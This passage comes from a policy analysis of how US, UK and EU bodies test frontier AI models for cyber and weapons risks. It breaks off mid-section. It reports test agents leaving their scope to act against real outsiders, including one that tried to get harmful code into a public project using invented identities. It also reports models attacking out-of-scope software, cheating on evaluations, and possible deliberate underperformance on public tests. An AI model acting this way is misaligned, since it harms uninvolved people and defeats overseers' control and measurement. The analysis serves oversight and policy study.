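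Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Berg (2026), in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*, quotes the group describing the framework as part of a "secret de facto regulatory regime". The first response, in mid-September, was 132 pages long. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost all of it redacted and learned little beyond the names of two officials involved.

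On 30 October the government refused to release any of another 30 records, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. It had to supply an index describing each record, however. One record is a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

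The government cites three of the act's exemptions for this document. Exemption 1 covers classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, and Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations and legally privileged material.

Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the August report that the framework was unclassified. The report may have been wrong, or only part of the document may be classified. Officials may also have classified it later, which Executive Order 13526 allows even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official takes part in the decision. Exemption 5 may also be hard to defend. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exemption doesn't generally protect final decisions that an agency treats as its working law. The government could answer that a voluntary framework isn't law of any kind.

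The act also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government says none of the 30 records has such a part. This is surprising for the framework, because some of its likely contents, such as the 30-day access period, are already in the published order.

A seven-page document also has little room for test questions or attack methods. Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggests that the government may have little to hide yet because the science is so young. The column also defends some secrecy because early access could give the government an advantage in cyber operations. That is a reason to keep results and techniques secret, but it doesn't explain why companies shouldn't be able to read the rules for submitting a model.

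Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that outside evaluation is useful because it gives the public a second opinion on a developer's claims. If people don't know the criteria or who the evaluators are, they can't tell whether a model passed on its merits or through political connections. The article accepts secrecy for details that would help attackers, but not for the definition of a covered model or the general criteria.

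Export controls offer a precedent for this division. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government has long published the limits above which encryption or computing hardware needs review, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes a public screening measure for AI models, alongside a classified benchmark.

A screening measure for cyber ability would be harder to choose than one for hardware. A chip's maker can measure its processing speed, but a model's apparent skill depends on the test. Suppose the government set a limit of 60% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, the center's public set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 (70.5%) and Mythos Preview (65.6%) would both need review. With a limit of 50% on ExploitBench, only Mythos Preview would need it. A developer could also train its model to do badly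 on the public test. Still, honest developers could use the measure to tell when to contact the government, which they can't do with a classified threshold.

### The Federation's proposals

The Federation of American Scientists' October 2026 proposals would keep the classified benchmark secret and add outside checks. Federally funded research centers would assess models, and NIST would write public criteria for choosing the trusted partners, in consultation with the directors of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would describe the functions a partner has to perform.

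Published criteria might require a partner to run a service that many people depend on and to be able to repair its software within days. A regional power company could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could ask which requirement it had failed. Publishing the criteria would also be safer than publishing the list of partners, since thieves could use the list to choose targets for stealing access to the model. Criteria alone wouldn't rule out favoritism, because officials still wouldn't have to explain how they chose among qualified applicants.

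The Federation models its proposed assessments on FedRAMP, the program through which independent assessors check cloud services before federal agencies approve them. Assessors with clearances could examine the classified benchmark, which the public can't. Their work would partly substitute for public replication, but people outside the government would benefit only if the assessors could say publicly whether they agreed with the NSA.

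A separate proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), says that safety claims about AI systems rely entirely on tests by developers or by firms that developers select. This overlooks the government's own tests, but it is close to true for a member of the public judging a new American model, because the government's results seldom appear except in the developer's words.

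### What a report could safely disclose

Most of the information that readers need to judge a test isn't hazardous. If Larch, the hypothetical model, had reached the public and its developer had fixed any urgent problems, the center could publish the following about its unclassified cyber test:

| Item | What the report could contain | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Type of test | Expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which Larch had not seen | The challenges and their solutions |
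| Number of tasks | 12 challenges | Which ones Larch solved |
| Access | A version with reduced safeguards | How the developer's filters work |
| Time allowed | Two weeks, starting two months before trusted partners got the model | The developer's plans for later models |
| Uncertainty | 75% solved, with a standard error of about 13 points; still making progress at the step limit | The records of individual attempts |
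| Conclusion | Better at hacking than earlier models; no better in biology or chemistry | The NSA's results and threshold |

A reader could tell from these few facts that the test was small and that its score was probably below Larch's full ability. The center already publishes nearly all such information about Chinese models. One exception is in the GLM-5.2 assessment, where the description of the biology test omits the number of questions. Adding that number would let readers calculate the margin of error without helping anyone grow a pathogen.

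Less could safely be published about a classified test than about an unclassified one. The NSA could probably disclose how long it had a model and whether it used a version with reduced safeguards. It would have to be more careful about disclosing the type of task, which might point to a particular target, and the scores, which could gradually reveal the threshold.

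## How the United Kingdom and the European Union arrange the testing

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) regularly publishes test results on named American models, which the NIST center has largely stopped doing. Like the center, it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The European Commission has had the legal power to demand access to a model since 2 August 2026, but it relies on outside experts for much of the testing.

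### The British institute

AISI is a directorate of a government department, not a standards body. The British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory do the kind of work that NIST does in the United States. AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026. The government announced on 21 July that it would abolish that department, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). AISI moves to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. The Cabinet Office now both tests AI for dangers and leads on its adoption in the civil service.

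AISI's budget is about £66 million a year, according to reporter.gr, and Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government body of its kind. It had more than 30 researchers on its technical team by May 2024, according to its own updates, and it has hired from Google DeepMind and Oxford. It has no founding statute, so Parliament supervises it mainly by questioning ministers and officials. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026), a Commons committee chair, complained to AISI's director that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute and got no answer until September.

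AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps British organizations defend their networks. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency and its counterpart to the NSA. Adam Beaumont, AISI's director in 2025, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. AISI also works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and its criminal misuse team works with the Home Office, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.

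Unlike the American government, the British government doesn't divide the testing by secrecy. Its classification levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret, and Official covers nearly all everyday government work, so it has no separate unclassified category to assign to a civilian body. One institute can in principle run a test, brief cleared colleagues at GCHQ on all of it, and publish part of it.

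AISI's published results usually include the model's name, its scores, the number of attempts and the limits of the test. In a 2024 statement of its approach, AISI reserved the right to withhold proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. It tends to describe weaknesses in safeguards in more general terms, which tells attackers that jailbreaks exist but not how to make one. In December 2025, it reported that every system it had tested could be bypassed in some way, and that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over successive models, as Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* recounts.

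Britain's Freedom of Information Act protects the most sensitive material by exempting any information that GCHQ supplied or that relates to it, even if disclosure would do no harm.

### What the 2026 cyber tests found

AISI tests models on 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

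Such tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. In the range called The Last Ones, the model attacks a company's network in 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control. AISI estimates that this would take people 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

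AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts in May. The earlier version had completed it in 3 of 10. This difference is weak evidence of progress. If two equally capable versions made 10 attempts each and succeeded nine times in total, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time.

The newer version's result is more convincing on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version got stuck on the ordinary computer systems before reaching the industrial equipment, while the May version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also solved The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch and 3 of 10 according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

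Neither range had defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. From the April results, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research domains and automated protection on its machines. The NCSC helped review the design. AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find in the earlier ranges, but not in this one. The model had to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research domain.

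AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical time and cost:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
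| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

If the 12 runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is probably at least 78% (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% interval). How it would do on a real company's network is much less certain. AISI disabled the models' safeguards and an important Windows protection, and there was no security team to respond. AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The result therefore mostly measures what the models can do once they are inside a network. AISI plans to test starting points both outside and inside the network in its next version.

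Because of the link with the NCSC, defenders got advice along with the result. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help. He told organizations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to fix vulnerabilities within hours. But he also said the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

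### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a machine used for a cyber test. Over the previous three days, some of the models being tested had acted against real people and organizations on the live internet (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

AISI ran seven models on two ranges, 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs, the models took 19 actions outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although it said the margin was narrow in several cases.

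Dividing nine by 43 suggests that Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs, but that rate is unreliable because the runs influenced each other. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to OpenAI, the task prompt listed which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not. The agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the open internet. In some runs AISI had also set up the task wrongly, so that the agent believed there was no solution within the rules. This error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents did the same in some runs where the task was solvable.

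A developer's filters protect outsiders as well as limiting customers. When a government tester has the filters turned off and connects the model to the internet, it takes over responsibility for protecting outsiders who have not agreed to the test and do not know about it. The maintainer who rejected the code was one of these outsiders and unknowingly served as one of the test's last safeguards.

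AISI had some warning of this. A week before it discovered the incident, it had published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so it knew that they looked for routes its staff had not intended. It acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. A tester's duty of care therefore has to include reassessing containment for each new model, even if the test hasn't changed.

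AISI took longer to detect the agents' activity than to respond to it. It stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and it notified GitHub, where the agents had been active, before publishing its account. It planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It is now adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and its staff must justify internet access for each test. These controls can make tests less realistic. For example, AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, but a real attacker would have internet access.

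In September AISI published a test of similar behavior in a full simulation, where the models could not affect any outsiders. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with the model's cyber classifiers off. GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked software outside that scope.

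GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval. The figures may be too high or too low, because the model might have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation.

### How AISI lost and regained access

AISI's access to American models depends on voluntary agreements with developers and, in practice, on the US government. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of the few organizations that had both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI.

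Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A senior American official said this had been the policy with every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

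The stated reason, securing American systems first, makes sense for a model that is very good at finding software flaws. A short delay gives American agencies time to patch those systems, and each additional tester increases the risk that the model or its findings will leak. But the delay also gives British testers less time to find any weakness that the Americans missed.

It is unclear whether the request is the reason Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organization outside the United States had the model, and that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

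On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a speech that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he had worked with the US government to keep AISI's access to models before release. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

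### The European Commission's power to demand a model

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, gives the Commission a right of access that neither the NIST center nor AISI has. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token of training text, so a model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would pass the limit:

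6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office checks this work mainly through documents. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate the model itself if the documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The procedure has several steps:

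1. The AI Office may first discuss the developer's own testing and safeguards with the developer.
2. It consults the European AI Board, which represents the member states.
3. The Commission sends a request that states its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline.
4. The developer provides access through an API or other technical means, which can include source code.
5. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model, or have it withdrawn or recalled from the European market.

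A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any formal demand for a model in the first four months. The power can still encourage developers to cooperate in the first, informal step, because they know the Commission can insist. Several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a code of practice under which they give the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release the model.

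The AI Office can run an evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, including members of a scientific panel of up to 60 people. The panel can also alert the office to a dangerous model. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, covering weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. Contractors let the Commission test models before it has hired a large staff of its own, but they may work for developers too, so the Commission has to check them for conflicts of interest.

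Two limits make the Commission's power under the Act less useful for national security. First, the Act doesn't cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission will usually get access only after release. A model offered only to American organizations, as Mythos 5.1 was at first, isn't on the European market. Second, national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The Commission can treat a model's help with a biological weapon as a systemic risk to the public, but it has no intelligence agency, so it would need a member state's help to build a classified test.

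### The three arrangements compared

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | None to demand a model for testing; export controls can force one off the market | None to demand a model for testing | Access on demand, backed by fines; can order a recall |
| Access | Voluntary agreements, before and after release | Voluntary agreements, subject to American policy | Mostly after release |
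| Secrecy | Separate unclassified and classified testers | One institute that works with GCHQ | Confidentiality rules for companies' secrets; national agencies hold most intelligence |
| Technical skill | A small civilian center, with specialists at the NSA and the national laboratories | A well-funded institute that builds its own ranges | The AI Office, with outside experts and contractors |

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical model from earlier, could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus. The NIST center or AISI could discover this before release, but could only advise the developer to wait. The Commission could order Larch off the European market, but probably not until people had been using it for weeks. If the developer had released the weights, a recall would do little about copies people had already downloaded.

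The American government has the most practical influence over developers because nearly all of them are in its territory, even though its testers have no right of access. Britain has less influence. AISI has the skill to test these models, but the dispute in September showed that a foreign government can interrupt its access to them. A British law requiring access would affect only developers that wanted to sell in Britain, and they could respond by delaying their releases there.

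### How allies share results

The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, exchange staff, and share research and access to models. They published a joint report on o1 that December. In July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in cyber ability. Open-weight models are the easiest to test jointly.

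When a model is closed, the developer's agreement with each institute determines what the institutes can tell each other. A company that gives AISI the design of a filter in confidence may not have agreed to let AISI share it with the NIST center. Sharing was simpler in the 2025 work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, because both companies had agreements with both institutes.

Governments can share classified findings through the Five Eyes, an intelligence arrangement between the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. The NSA and GCHQ have shared intelligence under a formal agreement since 1946. The country that produced a piece of intelligence normally controls who else may see it. GCHQ could tell cleared staff at AISI about an NSA test result, but those staff might be unable to repeat it to the model's developer or to the European Commission.

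Other allies mostly share methods. In the international network of testing bodies, Singapore led a 2025 exercise on whether AI agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and Britain led one on cybersecurity. The participants mainly wanted to find out where their methods differed, not which model was safer. AISI has also made agreements with Germany and Australia, and it gives away its testing software, Inspect, so that others can run tests in the same way. It can't share the questions in its held-out tests as freely, because each additional government that holds a copy makes a leak more likely.

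Sharing results is only a partial substitute for sharing models. In September the White House could have sent AISI the American test results while withholding the models. AISI could have warned the NCSC based on those results, but it could not have checked them or run the models on its own ranges to look for abilities the American tests did not cover.

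## Whether a standards body should do this work

Unlike Britain and the European Union, the United States gives this testing to a standards body. Supporters say that NIST is skilled at measurement, that companies that would hesitate to deal with an intelligence agency trust it, that others can reuse its methods, and that the center cannot punish a company for being candid. Critics reply that the center has too little money, no authority and no protection from political change, and that it has to promote the industry whose products it judges.

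### Measurement skill and the money to use it

NIST has spent more than a century working out how laboratories can get comparable results, and the center's guidance on statistics and cheating draws on that experience. NIST also knows how to run blind tests, such as its new AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data that developers have not seen. However, Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that the program is starting with image analysis in fields such as quantum science, which has little to do with weapons or hacking.

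Testing a model for dangerous abilities also requires people who know how attackers work and engineers who can bring out the model's full ability. The center can borrow experts on attackers from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, but it has to compete with developers to hire the engineers.

Congress gave the center up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If each technical employee costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, the full amount would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Most federal salaries are also capped just below $200,000, while OpenAI has offered up to $500,000 for a security investigator. The British institute, which has about eight times the budget, took five months to build its Zero Energy range. The center could afford few projects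 of that size.

More money would solve much of this without moving the work to another agency. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed authorizing $100 million a year, ten times the current amount. He withdrew the proposal in June because nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

### Trust and candor

OpenAI is the center's most prominent defender among developers. In June 2026 it called for giving the center more resources and responsibilities. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the center could do sophisticated testing and had relationships with the leading companies. A developer has reason to be more careful with the NSA than with the center, because the NSA also wants to use the models and might want to keep secret any software flaws they find.

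Developers might tell the NSA just as much. The agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview by April 2026, even while Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI's praise may also reflect a preference for a tester that cannot delay its products.

Aviation offers better evidence that candor depends on who receives the information. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have reported their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before analyzing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the program but asked NASA to run it, because pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. By the same reasoning, a developer whose model nearly escaped a test environment might tell the NIST center but not a regulator that could fine the company.

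However, the aviation program works alongside the FAA, a regulator that can ground unsafe aircraft. Its example supports keeping enforcement powers out of the center, but not out of the government as a whole. The center is also less separate from enforcement than NASA is, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick oversees both the center and the export-control bureau that helped take Claude Fable 5 off the market in June.

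A standards body can also have legal powers. After the collapse of the World Trade Center, Congress passed the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, which lets NIST's investigators enter the site of a building failure and subpoena evidence. They may not assign fault, and nobody can use their reports in a lawsuit for damages. A similar law for AI could require developers to give the center access to their models while reducing the legal risk of receiving its findings.

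### Methods that others can reuse

The center publishes its methods so that companies, universities and other governments can apply them. According to NIST, the center also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, to support evaluation of AI models for a federal purchasing program called USAi.

Members of Congress still turn to NIST for voluntary standards. Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on 22 October 2026. Under the bill, NIST and industry would develop standards for detecting distillation attacks, in which outsiders extract a model's valuable abilities, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The bill went to the House Science Committee.

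The center can help outsiders in this way only if officials let it publish. When the White House told it in June to pause its public model reports, analysts told the Wall Street Journal that a civilian agency's openness was unlikely to survive if security agencies gained more control. So far this prediction has been partly right, since the center has kept publishing methods but hardly any results for American models.

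Producing reusable methods is also a weak reason for NIST to run the tests itself. For encryption products, NIST writes the standard and accredits private laboratories, which test the products against it. NIST and its Canadian partner then check the laboratories' reports and issue certificates. The center could similarly write methods for AI tests and let others run them, but its staff would find it harder to keep the methods realistic if they stopped testing frontier models.

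### Political change and the conflict of interest

Since 2023 the center has changed its name twice and its leaders more often. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. In April 2026 the White House asked Collin Burns to resign days after he became director, and some officials thought the request stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, where he had worked. Chris Fall replaced him and then left, which was the second change of leadership in three months, according to MeriTalk. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who now heads NIST, is also the center's acting director.

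A director who can lose the job this easily may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the administration or favors a company it dislikes. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or mute the center's findings. They gave no example of this happening, but their concern is still a reason for safeguards.

The center's duty to promote American AI is easier to document. The Commerce Department's 2025 announcement said the center would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI (quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*). In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five areas of focus for the center, including spreading AI through the American economy and shaping international conditions in favor of American AI, alongside secure deployment and protection from adversaries. The current mandate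 on NIST's website adds "U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

If the center found that a leading American model was as easy to hijack as a Chinese one, publishing the finding would help buyers but make the American model harder to sell abroad. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 1974, Congress split the commission and gave safety regulation to a separate agency.

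The case for such a split is weaker here because the center does not regulate anything. Its promotional role may help it get access, since companies have more reason to work with an agency that also helps them. A separate tester would still be more believable when it reported that an American model was safe.

### How the alternatives compare

| Arrangement | Skill and facilities | Likely candor from developers | Power over a release | Main threat to impartial results |
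|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST center as it is | Good at measurement; few staff | High | None | Pressure from the administration; duty to promote the industry |
| NSA in the lead | Best for cyber; needs help with biology and chemistry | Lower, because the NSA may want to use what it finds | Strong, if Congress makes testing mandatory | Secrecy; the NSA's own use of the models |
| Department of Energy | Best for nuclear; national laboratories with large computers | Uncertain | Strong, if Congress makes testing mandatory | The department's own AI projects with developers |
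| Center fixed in statute | As now, with room for a larger budget | High | None | As now, but an administration could not simply abolish the center |
| Private auditors | Varies by firm; few security clearances | High, if the developer chooses the auditor | None without a law or contract | Dependence on developers for work and access |
| White House control | Relies on other agencies' testers | Lower for a company in conflict with the administration | Large but informal | Direct political interest in the result |

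The NSA already leads classified cyber testing, but developers take part voluntarily. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want to make testing mandatory. Their American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them or deploying substantially modified versions. The agency would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release.

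Under this bill, the Commerce Department would write the regulations and the NSA would apply them. This division of roles partly answers the Federation of American Scientists' objection to Executive Order 14409, which lets the NSA's director both help set the standard and judge models by it.

The NSA would have 30 days for each evaluation and could add another 30. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. The rule protects companies from indefinite delay, but with too few testers, a developer could release a dangerous model before testing is complete. Suppose the NSA can test only one model at a time, each test takes 30 days, and four developers submit models on the same day. The NSA would finish two tests within the 60 days, and the developers of the other two models could release them without a completed test.

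Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the bill on 10 November 2026, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee.

### The Energy Department bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would give this work to the Department of Energy. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Developers would have to take part in the department's testing program and provide information on request, including the model's weights and training data. A developer that released a covered model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

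The Department of Energy could test AI models for nuclear risks without exposing Restricted Data to another agency. Its laboratories also employ biologists, chemists and computer scientists, and they have the approved facilities and large computers that the NIST center lacks. If the laboratories had the weights, they could test the models more thoroughly.

The threshold is based on the amount of computing used in training, which is only a rough guide to danger. A developer could train a smaller model specifically on software vulnerabilities and stay below the limit. The department also has a conflict of interest. Since November 2025 it has led the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI, and it works on that program with some of the companies it would test.

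The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and had not become law by October 2026. That month, KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reported that Congress had passed no broad AI regulation.

### A center that Congress makes permanent

Obernolte's bill would keep the work at NIST and write the center into law. It would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the abbreviation CAISI. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026.

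Authorization only sets a ceiling on funding, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately each year. The bill also limits how many "critical technical experts" the center may hire. Roll Call reports that Obernolte proposed removing that limit but withdrew the amendment. A future administration could therefore keep the center open, as the law would require, but leave it too small to do much.

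The bill began as part of a larger draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, which would also override many state AI laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported on the draft in June, before Obernolte and Trahan split it into 11 bills. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte said the pieces could be recombined for a vote in December. That might speed up the center's bill, but members who support the center could vote against the combined bill because they oppose its limits on state laws.

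Making the center permanent would not necessarily give it more authority. When the center was renamed in 2025, Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said Congress needed to provide both "sufficient resources and authority" (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Obernolte's bill deals mainly with resources.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes another permanent arrangement, a federally funded research center sponsored by the Commerce Department, because no existing federal institution has enough flexibility, scale and technical depth. A contractor would run the laboratory, so it could hire faster and pay more than the civil service. But the Commerce Department would expect the laboratory to promote American AI products abroad, so it would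 have the same conflict of interest as the NIST center.

### Private auditors and the September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes three commitments: internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep these commitments.

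Outside auditors can examine things that a government test of a model does not cover, such as whether employees follow the company's rules for guarding the weights. Auditing firms can grow quickly because developers have money to pay them. Gottheimer argues that auditors cannot replace government reviews because they lack capacity and security clearances. Auditors also depend on the companies, which can limit their access or stop using them.

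Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role was left for government testing if companies set up their own evaluations and hire outside evaluators (La Nación). One answer is that the government can apply the same held-out test to every company's model, which an auditor working for one developer cannot do.

The government could also supervise the auditors. After accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, whose auditor had approved its misleading accounts, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies. The accord creates no such board for AI. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would go further than the accord by requiring frontier developers to undergo review by "independent verification organizations", which NIST could plausibly accredit as it does encryption laboratories. Its sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and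 it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

### Control from the White House

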